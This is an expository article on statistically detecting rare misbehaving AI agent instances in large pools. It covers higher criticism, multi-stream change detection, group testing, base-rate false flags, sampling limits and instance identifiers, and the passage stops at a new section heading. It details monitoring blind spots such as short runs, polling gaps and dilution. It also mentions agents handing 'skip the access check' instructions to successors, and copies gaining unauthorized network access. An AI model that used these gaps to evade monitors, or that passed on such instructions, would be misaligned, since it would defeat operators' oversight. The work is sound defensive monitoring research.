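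Statisticians call this situation a sparse mixture. Yuri Ingster, a Russian mathematician, worked out in the 1990s when anyone can detect one at all. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, give his result for the following model. Either all n values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or a fraction ε of them come from one with mean μ instead. Write

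ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n),

so that β measures how rare the bad values are and r how far they shift. The detection boundary is

ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4,

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1.

If r is above ρ(β), the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both go to zero as n grows. If r is below it, the two chances add up to nearly 1 for any test, which is hardly better than guessing. For n = 10,000, √(2 log n) is about 4.29, and the shift at the boundary is this number times √ρ(β). The table extends the formula to its end points, β = 1/2 and β = 1.

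| Bad instances in 10,000 | β | Shift at the detection boundary, in standard deviations | Shift that moves the pool mean by three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 300 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.5 | near 0 | 3 |

These boundaries are limits for very large pools, and they understate the shift needed for detection in a pool of 10,000. One instance shifted by 4.3 standard deviations crosses the 4.75 threshold only about a third of the time. The "near 0" entry is the most misleading. If 100 instances each shift by half a standard deviation, the pool mean moves by half a standard error, which is too little to detect reliably, and no other test does much better.

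The theory is more useful for choosing between tests. In the limit, no test beats the maximum when β is at least 3/4, which in this pool means about ten bad instances or fewer. With more bad instances, a better test exists. Fisher's method, which adds up the evidence from every instance, fails when β is above 1/2, which here means fewer than about 100 bad instances.

### Higher criticism

Higher criticism does well across this whole range. It takes its name from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a score for the difference between the two numbers. Donoho and Jin extended it to all significance levels α up to some maximum, such as one half, and took the largest score:

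HC = max over α of √n [F(α) − α] / √(α(1 − α)).

Here an instance's p-value is the chance that an ordinary instance would have a value at least as high, and F(α) is the fraction of instances with p-values of α or less. In effect, the operator counts the instances above every possible threshold, not just three standard deviations, and keeps the most surprising result. The operator doesn't need to know beforehand how many instances are bad or how far they have shifted.

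Trying many thresholds requires a stricter limit. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports simulations in which a limit of about 4.0 keeps false alarms at 1% for pools of this size, provided the score ignores p-values below 1/n. Otherwise the smallest p-value often dominates the score, and the limit rises to about 10. With 100 instances shifted by two standard deviations, the expected score at the three-sigma threshold alone is 4.3, so higher criticism would usually raise an alarm.

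But near the boundary, the method may need far more data than any operator has. The 2004 paper includes a case with r = 0.05 and β = 1/2, which is detectable in theory. In this case, a sample of ten billion contains 100,000 bad values, each shifted by about 1.5 standard deviations. Even at the most informative threshold, the expected score is only 2.29, below the approximate limit of 2.50.

The method also needs accurate p-values. Donoho and Jin applied it to the activity of 3,571 genes in leukaemia patients and got a score of 6.1. Under the theoretical distribution, the probability of a score that high was about 5 in 100,000. When they shuffled the real data to see what scores would arise by chance, the probability was about 1 in 100, which is 200 times higher. Both results suggest a real difference, but the second is weaker evidence. An operator who takes p-values from a textbook distribution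 instead of past runs could overstate the evidence in the same way every hour.

### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing which instance it is

When 100 bad instances are shifted up by two standard deviations, about 29 instances across the pool are more than three standard deviations above normal. Roughly 16 of these are bad and 13 are ordinary. An operator who stops all 29 will interrupt 13 ordinary runs and miss the other 84 bad instances, whose values fall below the threshold.

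Donoho and Jin therefore distinguish a detectable region, where a test can show that some values have shifted, from a smaller identifiable region inside it, where a test can also identify which ones. For a single bad instance the two regions nearly coincide, because the value that sets off the alarm belongs to the instance responsible. As the bad instances become more numerous and their shifts smaller, the difference between the regions grows. Being unable to identify every bad instance matters less if they share a cause. Sixteen transcripts are probably enough to show that all the bad runs used the same broken test environment, and the operator can then look up every other run that used it.

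### Many data streams over time

The tests so far use one value from each instance, but a long agent run produces a sequence of values, perhaps one per step, and a serving replica produces them for days. Statisticians call such a sequence a stream and study how quickly an operator can detect a change in a few of many streams without knowing which ones are affected.

Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, gives each stream its own CUSUM and raises an alarm when the total of the CUSUMs is too high. The method assumes that the streams are independent and that the operator knows how the data behave before and after a change. The streams don't all have to change at the same moment, which is useful if a bad instruction reaches agents one by one. The drawback, which *Optimal Sequential Detection in Multi-Stream Data* also mentions, is a long delay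 when only a few streams change, because the total includes noise from all the others.

Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce that noise by assuming that each stream has a probability p₀ of being among those that change. For each stream and each possible starting time, they add up the observations since that time and standardize the sum to get a score U, replacing negative scores with zero. Their chart plots

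Σ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(U²/2)),

where the sum runs over the streams and the chart uses whichever starting time makes it largest. With p₀ = 0.1, a stream with U = 1 adds only 0.06 to the total, while one with U = 4 adds 5.7. The method doesn't need to know the size of the change. It does assume independent, normally distributed observations with a known baseline, and that all the streams that change do so together.

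Xie and Siegmund compared these methods on 100 simulated streams, with each method set to give a false alarm about once in 5,000 steps. When one stream shifted by one standard deviation, the maximum detected the change in 25.5 steps on average, their own method in 31.6 and Mei's in 53.2. When ten streams shifted, their method was fastest at 6.7 steps, followed by Mei's at 9.6 and the maximum at 12.6.

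In *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024) ran a similar comparison on 10,000 streams and added higher criticism, which they applied at each step to the p-values of the separate CUSUMs. The shift is apparently one standard deviation again, since their delays for 100 streams closely match Xie and Siegmund's. The table gives the mean number of steps to an alarm. The simulations stopped after 1,000 steps, so a method with an average close to 1,000 hardly ever raised an alarm.

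| Streams that change, out of 10,000 | Fisher's sum | Smallest p-value | Higher criticism | Xie and Siegmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no alarm | 25.8 | 25.8 | 64.5 |
| 10 | 998 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 263 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Fisher's sum never signalled in trials with one bad stream, but when all 10,000 streams changed, it detected the change at the first step. Higher criticism is the safest choice if the operator doesn't know how many streams will change, although it is slower than Xie and Siegmund's method when 100 or 1,000 do. When only one stream is bad, even the fastest methods need about 26 observations from it to detect the change, so an agent run that ends after 15 steps would usually be over before the alarm.

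Sending every observation to one place can also use a lot of bandwidth. Liu, Zhang and Mei (2016), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, compute a statistic W locally for each stream and add up only the part above a threshold b, max(W − b, 0). Streams that look normal contribute nothing, so they don't have to report. The method assumes the streams are independent, but agents that share tools and test environments rarely are. Liu and colleagues suggest first modeling the normal shared variation and then monitoring what is left over. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, adapt Xie and Siegmund's method to streams that drift gradually instead of jumping, which might suit an agent that takes a little more liberty with each step.

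### Percentiles and variances

Many operators already chart percentiles, but the 99th percentile barely responds to a single extreme instance. In a pool of 10,000, it is roughly the hundredth-largest value. One extremely bad run moves it by one rank, while chance moves it by about ten ranks from hour to hour. The effect is again about 0.1 standard errors, however extreme the run is. The 99.99th percentile does better, but in this pool it is practically the maximum.

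The variance gives more weight to extreme values because it squares them. One instance shifted by d standard deviations raises the pool's variance by about d²/n of its usual value. For normally distributed data the standard error of the variance is √(2/n) of that value, so the shift in standard errors is

d²/√(2n).

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the variance shifts by 0.7 standard errors, seven times the shift in the mean but still too small to trigger an alarm. The shift in the variance reaches three standard errors when d is about 21, compared with 300 for the mean. Long tails make the variance much noisier, and a rise doesn't show which instance caused it.

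Computing an exact variance for thousands of machines takes a lot of data traffic. *Communication-efficient Distributed Variance Monitoring* describes a method that tracks the variance approximately, within guaranteed bounds, as part of a system for finding machines with hidden faults. But an estimate that may be off by 5% would hide the bad run in the example, which raises the variance by only 1%.

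### Comparing each instance with the others

An extreme value also distorts the mean and standard deviation that an operator uses to judge it. In the earlier table of ten invented agent runs, the tool calls have a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 12, so run 9, with 58 calls, is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. A three-sigma rule would not flag it. No value in a group of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, because the maximum for a group of n is (n − 1)/√n.

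A leave-one-out comparison measures each run against only the other runs. The other nine runs have a mean of 20.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6, which puts run 9 about 24 standard deviations above them. The calculation takes little compute, since the software can keep the group's count, sum and sum of squares and subtract one run's contribution at a time. The method is most useful in small groups, such as ten agents working on the same task. In a group of 10,000, leaving out one run makes almost no difference because one run barely affects the totals.

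Two bad runs can hide each other. If run 10 had also made 58 calls, the leave-one-out score of run 9 would fall from 24 to 2.6. An operator can avoid this by comparing each run with the median and measuring spread as the typical distance from the median, as long as most of the runs are healthy. If all ten agents misbehave in the same way, comparing them with one another won't reveal the problem, and the operator needs an outside baseline.

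### Splitting the pool into subgroups

In a subgroup of m instances, one bad instance moves the subgroup's mean by d/√m standard errors. With d = 10, the shift reaches three standard errors only in subgroups of 11 or fewer, so splitting a large pool at random is a poor way to find one bad run. Subgroups are much better for finding several bad runs that share a task, a tool or a customer. In the following invented example, the monitor flags nearly the usual number of runs in the whole pool, but flags for one kind of task quadruple.

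| Task type | Runs this hour | Flagged in a usual hour | Flagged this hour | Upper three-sigma limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7,000 | 21 | 15 | 35 |
| Document work | 2,500 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Web browsing | 500 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 50 | 51 | 71 |

The low counts for coding and document work are ordinary variation that happens to cancel the rise in web browsing. Without this offset, the pool's total would have been 62, still well below its limit. A separate chart for web browsing signals at once.

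False alarms add up across subgroups, as they do across charts of several metrics. With 100 independent subgroups, at least one chart will give a false alarm in about 24% of hours. Widening the limits reduces false alarms, but it also reduces the sensitivity that splitting the pool was meant to provide. The operator also has to choose the right way to split the pool. If the 12 extra flags came from one customer whose runs were spread over all three task types, each row would rise by about four and no chart would signal. Charts of flag counts also give mild and severe cases equal weight, so a flat rate can hide growing severity, as one did at OpenAI.

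### Group testing

Repeated halving finds one bad instance in 10,000 with at most 14 tests. The operator tests half the pool, keeps whichever half contains the bad instance, and halves again. The statistician Robert Dorfman introduced the idea of testing groups instead of individuals in 1943, as a way to find syphilis among American draftees. As *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (2018) explains, a group tests positive if at least one member is infected, so when infections are rare the army would need far fewer tests than draftees. Whether anyone used the method at the time is uncertain, according to *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011). The same work gives a lower limit on the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find d bad items among n. The limit is of the order of d log(n/d), or about 100 for ten bad instances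 in 10,000.

Group testing works only if one bad member is enough to make the whole group test positive, and a group mean doesn't have this property. If an operator splits a pool of 10,000 in half, an instance ten standard deviations from the mean shifts the mean of its half by only 0.14 standard errors, so even the first test would do little better than chance. A suitable test for agents might be to check whether any member of the group has contacted a particular forbidden address. An operator can also pause half the agents and see whether an attack on an outside system stops, though this halts thousands of runs that have no part in the attack.

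Halving is also slow, because each test depends on the result of the last. At five minutes a test, 14 tests take 70 minutes, so an agent that runs for 45 minutes would finish before the search did. An operator can instead test 100 groups of 100 at the same time, then test all the members of the positive group at the same time. This takes 200 tests but only two rounds.

If exactly one instance is bad, one round is enough. The instances are numbered from 0 to 9,999, and each number is written in binary with 14 digits. The first group contains every instance whose first digit is 1, the second group every instance whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative result gives the bad instance's number in binary. If two instances are bad, their patterns overlap, and the result may identify an instance that is working normally. All these schemes make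 sense only when checking an instance takes a lot of resources, or when the operator can't see individual instances. If the software already has a reliable value for each instance, it can pick out the largest.

### When almost every flag is false

Checking each run separately avoids dilution, but it creates a different problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 100,000 is bad. A monitor flags 99% of bad runs (its recall) and mistakenly flags 0.1% of good ones (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 runs, it will flag

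1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 bad run and 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 good ones.

There are about 100 false flags for each true one, even though the monitor wrongly flags only one good run in a thousand. In the earlier pool of 960,000 runs a day, the monitor would raise about 960 false flags and nine or ten true ones each day, far more than the 50 or so transcripts a week that reach a person at Anthropic. For half of the flags to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

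Under these conditions, a chart of the flag rate mostly measures the monitor's mistakes. With 10,000 runs an hour, the monitor flags about 240 good runs and between two and three bad ones a day. The standard deviation of the daily total is more than 15. If misbehaviour becomes ten times as common, the total rises by about 21, or 1.4 standard deviations, which wouldn't trigger an alarm that day. A slight rise in the monitor's false positive rate, from 0.10% to 0.11%, has a similar effect.

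A monitor that checks every action has more chances to make a mistake in each run. Anthropic's monitor blocks about one action in 47,000. If every block were a mistake and each fell in a different run of 200 actions, about one good run in 235 would have an action blocked. That is about 0.4% of good runs, compared with 0.1% in the example.

The usual remedy is a second, more careful check of the flagged runs. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and makes its mistakes independently, it cuts the 100 false flags to an average of 0.1, and about nine in ten of the remaining flags are true. But the two monitors will probably share some mistakes, such as flagging a legitimate security test as an attack. If the second one wrongly confirms 10% of the false flags, ten false flags remain for every true one. The second check also can't recover a bad run that the first one missed. Reading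 a random sample of unflagged runs could find one, but if one run in 100,000 is bad, a reviewer would have to read about 70,000 transcripts for an even chance of seeing any bad run, flagged or not.

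## What short lifetimes and sampling leave unseen

A monitor that checks actions one at a time can gather evidence about an instance only while it runs. If an instance stops after five actions, the monitor has five chances to detect a problem. An operator who polls the pool or reads a sample of transcripts may miss that instance entirely.

### Five actions compared with a hundred

Suppose a monitor flags 1% of an ordinary instance's actions and 20% of a bad one's, independently each time. The chance of at least one flag in m actions is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the chance of a flag on each action. After five actions, this gives

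bad instance: 1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%,

ordinary instance: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

In a pool of 10,000 with one bad instance, an operator who investigates every instance flagged at least once in its first five actions has to clear about 490 ordinary ones for a two-in-three chance of finding the bad one. After 100 actions, the bad instance will have 20 flags on average and an ordinary instance will have one, which makes them easy to tell apart.

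| Actions completed | Flags needed for an investigation | Ordinary instances investigated, out of 10,000 | Chance of catching the bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 490 | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 79% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

If a monitor flags 20% of a bad instance's actions and 1% of a good one's, each flag multiplies the odds that an instance is bad by 20 (0.20/0.01), and each unflagged action multiplies them by about 0.81 (0.80/0.99). If one instance in 10,000 is bad, observing five actions with one flag raises the odds to only about 1 in 1,200. For a bad instance, it typically takes about 21 actions for the odds to reach even and about 32 for them to reach 99 to 1.

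These figures are optimistic because a monitor may repeat the same mistake throughout a run, for example by flagging every step of a legitimate security test. But even in a short run, a single action can be conclusive, such as an attempt to contact an address that no legitimate task involves.

### A control chart for one instance

Even if an operator gives every instance its own control chart, a short run may end before the chart signals. A CUSUM that needs 10.4 points on average to detect a one-sigma shift will usually miss the shift in an instance that ends after six points. To cross the limit within six points, the instance's values would have to average at least 1.33 standard deviations above the baseline, but a one-sigma shift raises their expected average by only one standard deviation.

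Tighter limits would shorten the delay, but they would also trigger more false alarms from ordinary instances. If 960,000 instances a day each contribute six points to a chart with three-sigma limits, the operator already gets about 15,600 false alarms a day.

The instance's own baseline takes even longer to establish. In *On the Sample Size Problem for X̄ and X Shewhart Control Charts*, Charles Quesenberry (1992) simulated control charts whose limits were estimated from a limited number of single measurements. With the true limits, the run length has a mean and standard deviation of about 370 points. With limits estimated from 100 measurements, the mean rose to 574 and the standard deviation to about 1,218.

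The longer average time to a false alarm is misleading because a few charts with very wide limits hardly ever signal and raise the average. Other charts have limits that are too narrow and give a false alarm almost at once. An error in a chart's estimated limits affects every later point on that chart. Quesenberry recommended estimating the limits from at least 300 measurements. By that standard, an agent that takes 200 actions finishes before it has produced enough data to set its limits.

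### Borrowing a baseline from the pool

Manufacturers have the same difficulty when a machine makes 15 parts of one design and then switches to another. One remedy in SAS's *Short Run Process Control* is to subtract each product's target value from its measurements and divide by that product's standard deviation, so that different products can share a chart. An operator of AI agents can do the same with task types, using each type's mean and standard deviation from past runs.

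Quesenberry's Q charts also work when the mean or the standard deviation is unknown. If both are, the method compares each new measurement Xᵣ with all the earlier ones:

tᵣ = √[(r − 1)/r] × (Xᵣ − X̄ᵣ₋₁)/Sᵣ₋₁,

where X̄ᵣ₋₁ and Sᵣ₋₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the first r − 1 measurements. While nothing changes, tᵣ follows Student's t distribution with r − 2 degrees of freedom, which has very long tails when r is small. The method then replaces tᵣ with the value that has the same cumulative probability under a standard normal distribution. The result is the Q statistic, and an operator can plot it against limits of ±3 from the third measurement onwards. If the pool supplies both the mean μ₀ and the standard deviation σ₀, the statistic is simply (Xᵣ − μ₀)/σ₀ and plotting can begin with the first measurement.

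*On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (Quesenberry, 1993) measured how much the borrowed values help. Each simulation produced some normal measurements, followed by 30 that were one standard deviation higher. The table shows how often an EWMA chart of the Q statistics first signalled during those 30 points. Without the shift, it would do so about 4% of the time.

| Normal measurements before the shift | Neither value known | Only standard deviation known | Only mean known | Both known |
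|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 31% | 73% | 98% |
| 20 | 54% | 72% | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 91% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

A chart that relies on the instance's own history does little better than chance with five normal measurements. Knowing the usual mean helps far more than knowing the usual standard deviation. Quesenberry also found EWMA and CUSUM charts more sensitive than the ordinary three-sigma test in a later study of Q charts for proportions, which suit flag rates.

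*On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) calls the normal period before a shift the chart's "learning time". A chart has some learning time if the agent it tracks reads a malicious document at its fiftieth step, but none if the agent has a bad instruction from the start, which contaminates the baseline from the first step. Quesenberry points out that even a later change can fade from the chart, because the shifted values enter the running mean and inflate the standard deviation.

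A baseline from the pool avoids these problems but has a limitation of its own, since ordinary instances differ from one another. Suppose the number of tool calls per minute varies within each instance with a standard deviation of 1, and the long-run averages of ordinary instances also differ with a standard deviation of 1. An instance's average over m minutes then varies around the pool mean with a standard deviation of

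√(1 + 1/m).

This is 1.10 after five minutes and 1.005 after 100 minutes, so waiting longer barely helps. Separate baselines for each task type reduce the differences if the operator has enough past runs of each type.

### Instances that end between two polls

Monitoring software often polls servers at fixed intervals to check which instances are running. If it polls every 60 seconds, it will record an instance that lives for 10 seconds only if a poll falls within those 10 seconds. The chance of that is one in six, so polling will miss about 500 of 600 such instances. In general, the chance of recording an instance is its lifetime divided by the polling interval, up to a maximum of 1.

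The calculation assumes that launch times are unrelated to polling times. If a scheduler always starts a 10-second agent exactly on the minute and the software polls 30 seconds past each minute, the software will never record that agent. Polling at random times restores the one-in-six chance. Polling every 10 seconds would find every instance, but typically only once, which isn't enough to show how its behaviour changes.

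Cumulative counters capture some of what polling misses. If the software keeps running totals of launches and errors, each poll shows how many occurred since the last one, including those from instances that have ended. The totals must be stored outside the instance, or counts added since the last poll will be lost when it shuts down. To connect an error with an instance, the software also needs to write a record when each instance launches and another when it ends. The launcher should write the first record, since an instance that crashes immediately may never write one.

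### Why a snapshot contains too many long runs

A list of the instances running at one moment is not a representative sample of all the runs that day. Suppose 1,000 runs start every hour, of which 900 last two minutes and 100 last two hours. By Little's law, the number running at once is

short runs: 900 per hour × 1/30 hour = 30,

long runs: 100 per hour × 2 hours = 200.

Short runs make up 90% of all runs but only 13% of the snapshot. The mean lifetime is 13.8 minutes across all runs and about 105 minutes across those in the snapshot. Statisticians call this length bias, and it occurs because a run's chance of being in progress at any moment is proportional to how long it lasts.

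Length bias can badly distort an estimate of misbehaviour. If 1% of the short runs are bad and none of the long ones are, the true rate is 0.9% of all runs. In an average snapshot, only 0.13% of the runs are bad, about a seventh of the true rate. If only the long runs were bad, the snapshot would overstate the rate instead. Choosing random actions for review also favours long runs, because a run with 500 actions is 100 times as likely to supply one as a run with five.

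An operator can correct the estimate by weighting each run in the snapshot by one divided by its lifetime. But the lifetime isn't known until the run ends, and on average a run in a snapshot is half finished. If the operator keeps a list of launches, it's simpler to sample from that list and read each transcript after the run ends.

### Drawing a bad run in a random sample

In a random sample of runs, short and long runs have the same chance of selection. Let s be the sampling rate and k the number of bad runs that occur. The chance that the sample misses any one of them is 1 − s, so the chance that it includes at least one is

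1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For this chance to reach q, the number of bad runs must be about k = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − s).

| Sampling rate | Transcripts a day, if 960,000 runs finish | Bad runs for a 50% chance of drawing one | Bad runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,920 | about 346 | about 1,496 |
| 1% | 9,600 | about 69 | about 298 |
| 5% | 48,000 | about 14 | about 59 |

If only one run is bad, an operator who samples 0.2% of runs has a 1 in 500 chance of drawing it. In the earlier example, where a faulty test environment affected 300 runs in a day, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 45% at a 0.2% sampling rate and almost 100% at 5%. If a new model version makes every run misbehave, the first transcript sampled will contain the misbehaviour.

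The reviewer must also recognize a bad run after drawing it. If reviewers sample 5% of runs and recognize 70% of the bad ones they draw, each bad run has a 3.5% chance of being caught. The number of bad runs needed for a 50% chance of catching at least one then rises from 14 to about 19, and the number needed for a 95% chance rises from 59 to about 84.

Sampling individual model calls covers more runs than sampling whole runs, but shows less of each one. If the software picks 0.2% of calls at random, a run of 200 calls has a 33% chance of having at least one in the sample. But the reviewer sees that call in isolation, where it may look harmless, and it is unlikely to be the one that reveals a problem. If the software instead picks 0.2% of runs and keeps every call, the sample includes far fewer runs, but the reviewer can follow each from beginning to end.

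### What a clean sample proves

If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misbehaviour, the true rate may still be above zero. The rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit at about 3/n. It follows from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time.

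If a sample of 1,920 transcripts contains no bad runs, the upper limit on the rate of bad runs is therefore 0.16%, which still allows 1,500 among the day's 960,000. When a fraction s of runs is sampled and none is bad, the limit on the number of bad runs in the pool is about 3/s, whatever the pool's size. Sampling 5% gives a limit of 60. Sampling the same fraction of a larger pool gives a better estimate of the rate of misbehaviour, but it does not lower the limit on the number of bad runs.

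Reviewers would need 300,000 clean transcripts to show that fewer than one run in 100,000 is bad. At 1,920 a day, that would take about five months, and the operator will probably have changed the model by then. The sample also covers only the period it came from. If a faulty test environment appears on one day in a hundred, clean samples from the other 99 days don't show how many runs went bad that day. The upper limit of 3/n on the rate of bad runs also assumes that reviewers recognize every bad run they read. If they miss 30% of them, the limit rises to about 4.3/n.

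### What outlasts an instance

Stopping an instance ends its run but doesn't undo its actions. An agent may have saved a script in a shared folder or scheduled a job for the next day. It may have created an access key that remains valid for months, or sent messages that other agents will read as instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this mismatch between short-lived agents and their lasting effects as one way agent identity differs from older forms of machine identity.

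An agent can also write instructions for its successor, as one did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that an access check is broken and write "skip the access check" in its handover note. The next agent follows the instruction and copies it into its own note. The behaviour can last for days this way, even though each agent may run for only a few minutes.

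Linking the records in such a chain restores much of the evidence that short lifetimes remove. Twenty successive instances with five actions each provide 100 actions in total. If every instance continues the bad behaviour from the first example, the chain is expected to produce 20 flags, compared with one for an ordinary chain. An operator who scores each instance separately would mostly see runs with one flag or none.

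The link has to fit the problem, however. If the operator instead groups 1,000 instances under one customer account and only one is bad, the account would normally have about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of 7. The bad instance adds about one flag, which is too few to stand out from that variation, so dilution also occurs within a single account. The table compares five common links.

| Link | Instances in the group | Problem it can expose | Weakness |
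|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | An agent and the subagents it launched | One harmful job in many harmless-looking parts | Messages between unrelated agents create no such link |
| Task | Retries and successors on the same job | Bad instructions that pass from run to run | A resubmitted job may get a new task number |
| Prompt | Instances with the same instructions or document | A planted document or a faulty instruction | Small changes in wording defeat exact matching |
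| Model version | All instances of that version | A change in the whole pool | Far too broad for one bad run |
| Account | One user's or customer's instances | A human attacker or a stolen key | Attackers can use several accounts |

An operator can use these links only if the software records them during the run, for instance by storing the parent's identifier at launch.

### Identifiers for AI instances

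Ordinary account names and access tokens are too coarse to tell instances apart, because one user may run hundreds of agents under the same name. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each instance an ID that other parties could check. The ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that combines a code for the AI system with a code for the instance. The attributes could include a description of the system, a link to its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

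Copying makes it harder to decide what counts as the same instance. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when a user reloads it. If a user branches a session into two, each branch should get a new ID linked to the original. When software merges two instances, the result should also get a new ID, because the originals may still be running. These rules would let an investigator trace a bad instruction back to its source and forward to later copies.

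In one scenario described by Chan and colleagues, an agent launches subagents to make scam phone calls, possibly through several AI companies. The telephone service stores each subagent's ID with the record of its call, so investigators can trace the calls to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might get the same result by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. Saving time can matter, though, if the companies delete their logs after a few weeks.

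*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares instance IDs to the process numbers that an operating system uses to monitor or stop a running program. It also discusses identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a person or company that can be held accountable for them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, an identity record should contain the instance, its operator, who authorized it, its tools, the limits and duration of its authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions. An investigator could use such a record to group runs by several of the links in the table.

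The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that tracing AI agents' actions to people won't always be enough. They call this tracing "thin" identity and contrast it with "thick" identity, which would distinguish AI agents by their stable goals. In their opening story, a home assistant launches 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection, and the copies consult other companies' AI agents. Three months later, federal officers arrive to investigate unauthorized access to a defence contractor's network, but some of the AI agents involved no longer exist.

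One proposal is an "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. Its proponents predict that the AIs running an A-corp would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because trusting the wrong ones could lose them the entity's money and computing power. This prediction assumes that AIs pursue lasting goals and respond to financial loss, which is a strong assumption about an agent that runs for ten minutes. Even if the prediction is wrong, the certificates would make actions traceable to a human owner.

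### Objections to instance identifiers

Giving each instance its own identity may add too much overhead when a pool creates nearly a million instances a day. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) warns that extending network identity to short-lived instances could create unnecessary complexity, and suggests distinguishing the lasting "logical agent" from its current running presence. *SoulAuth* (2026) describes designs like this, in which an agent's identity and memory persist while its model and server change. An operator that adopts such a design still needs a record of each run to tell which run of the long-lived agent went wrong.

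At one kilobyte each, 960,000 launch records take up less than a gigabyte of storage a day. Issuing credentials, checking them and cancelling them when something goes wrong is a larger burden than storing the records. Xu (2026), in *AgentDID*, notes that existing systems assume central registration and lasting identifiers, and proposes credentials that agents manage themselves. *AIP* (2026) reduces the work for temporary subagents by using a public cryptographic key as the identifier, so another program can check the agent's signature without a registry lookup. But an agent that can create a new key at any time can abandon one with a bad record, so the key needs a reliable link to whoever launched the agent.

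The privacy objection is more serious. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the times and details of an instance's activities could reveal its user, and that attackers or governments could obtain a company's list of which user had which ID. Services could also track an ID across the internet, much as advertisers track people with cookies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that the records that make an audit possible can also be used to build a detailed profile of a person.

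*Private Again* (2026) argues that anonymity can have value of its own. If a temporary agent shops for someone without revealing who they are, the shop has less information it could use to discriminate against that person. The article therefore looks for ways to regulate abuse without forcing agents to identify the people they act for.

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove a single fact, such as permission to open a medical file, without revealing who it represents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes it in a scheme that ties each agent to an existing human identity. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls the approach promising but says it is still difficult to combine with current standards and regulations.

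Another reply is to let a trusted third party hold the name of whoever is behind an agent and release it only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which the national internet registry, CNNIC, issues the agents' identifiers, and different parties each hold part of the information about who is behind an agent. According to the paper, this doesn't remove the privacy risk but does make forced disclosure auditable. That is useful only if someone independent can inspect the audit trail.

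Much of this objection concerns identifiers that outsiders can see. An operator can connect runs within its own pool using internal identifiers that it never sends to a shop or a telephone company. These identifiers still need protection because they lead to stored transcripts, but they don't let other services track a user.

Identifiers can also be false or missing. *VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that earlier AI IDs were voluntary and had no security guarantees, and that industry systems assume an honest host. A dishonest host could forge an agent's actions. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) addresses this with a prototype that checks the operator's identity biometrically and produces cryptographic proof of which program ran. This proof makes it harder to substitute different code, but a correctly identified program can still follow a malicious instruction in its context.

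People can also keep their instances from being linked. Chan and colleagues note that a user can copy text from one session into another by hand, or run a model on private hardware without an ID. They therefore recommend limited trials in which services slow down agents without IDs instead of blocking them, and suggest focusing on uses such as large payments and contact with people. They leave open how long an ID's records should stay available after the instance ends, noting that storage is limited and that banks must keep some records for fixed periods. If the operator has deleted the transcript by the time an investigator finds the ID, the investigator may learn only that the instance existed.

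## Experiments with faults injected into agent systems

The calculations so far assume that a bad instance changes some number that a monitor records. Researchers can test this assumption by planting a fault in an AI system. They then know which cases are bad, so they can measure how many the monitors detect and how often the monitors raise false alarms.

### Planted errors that no monitor detected

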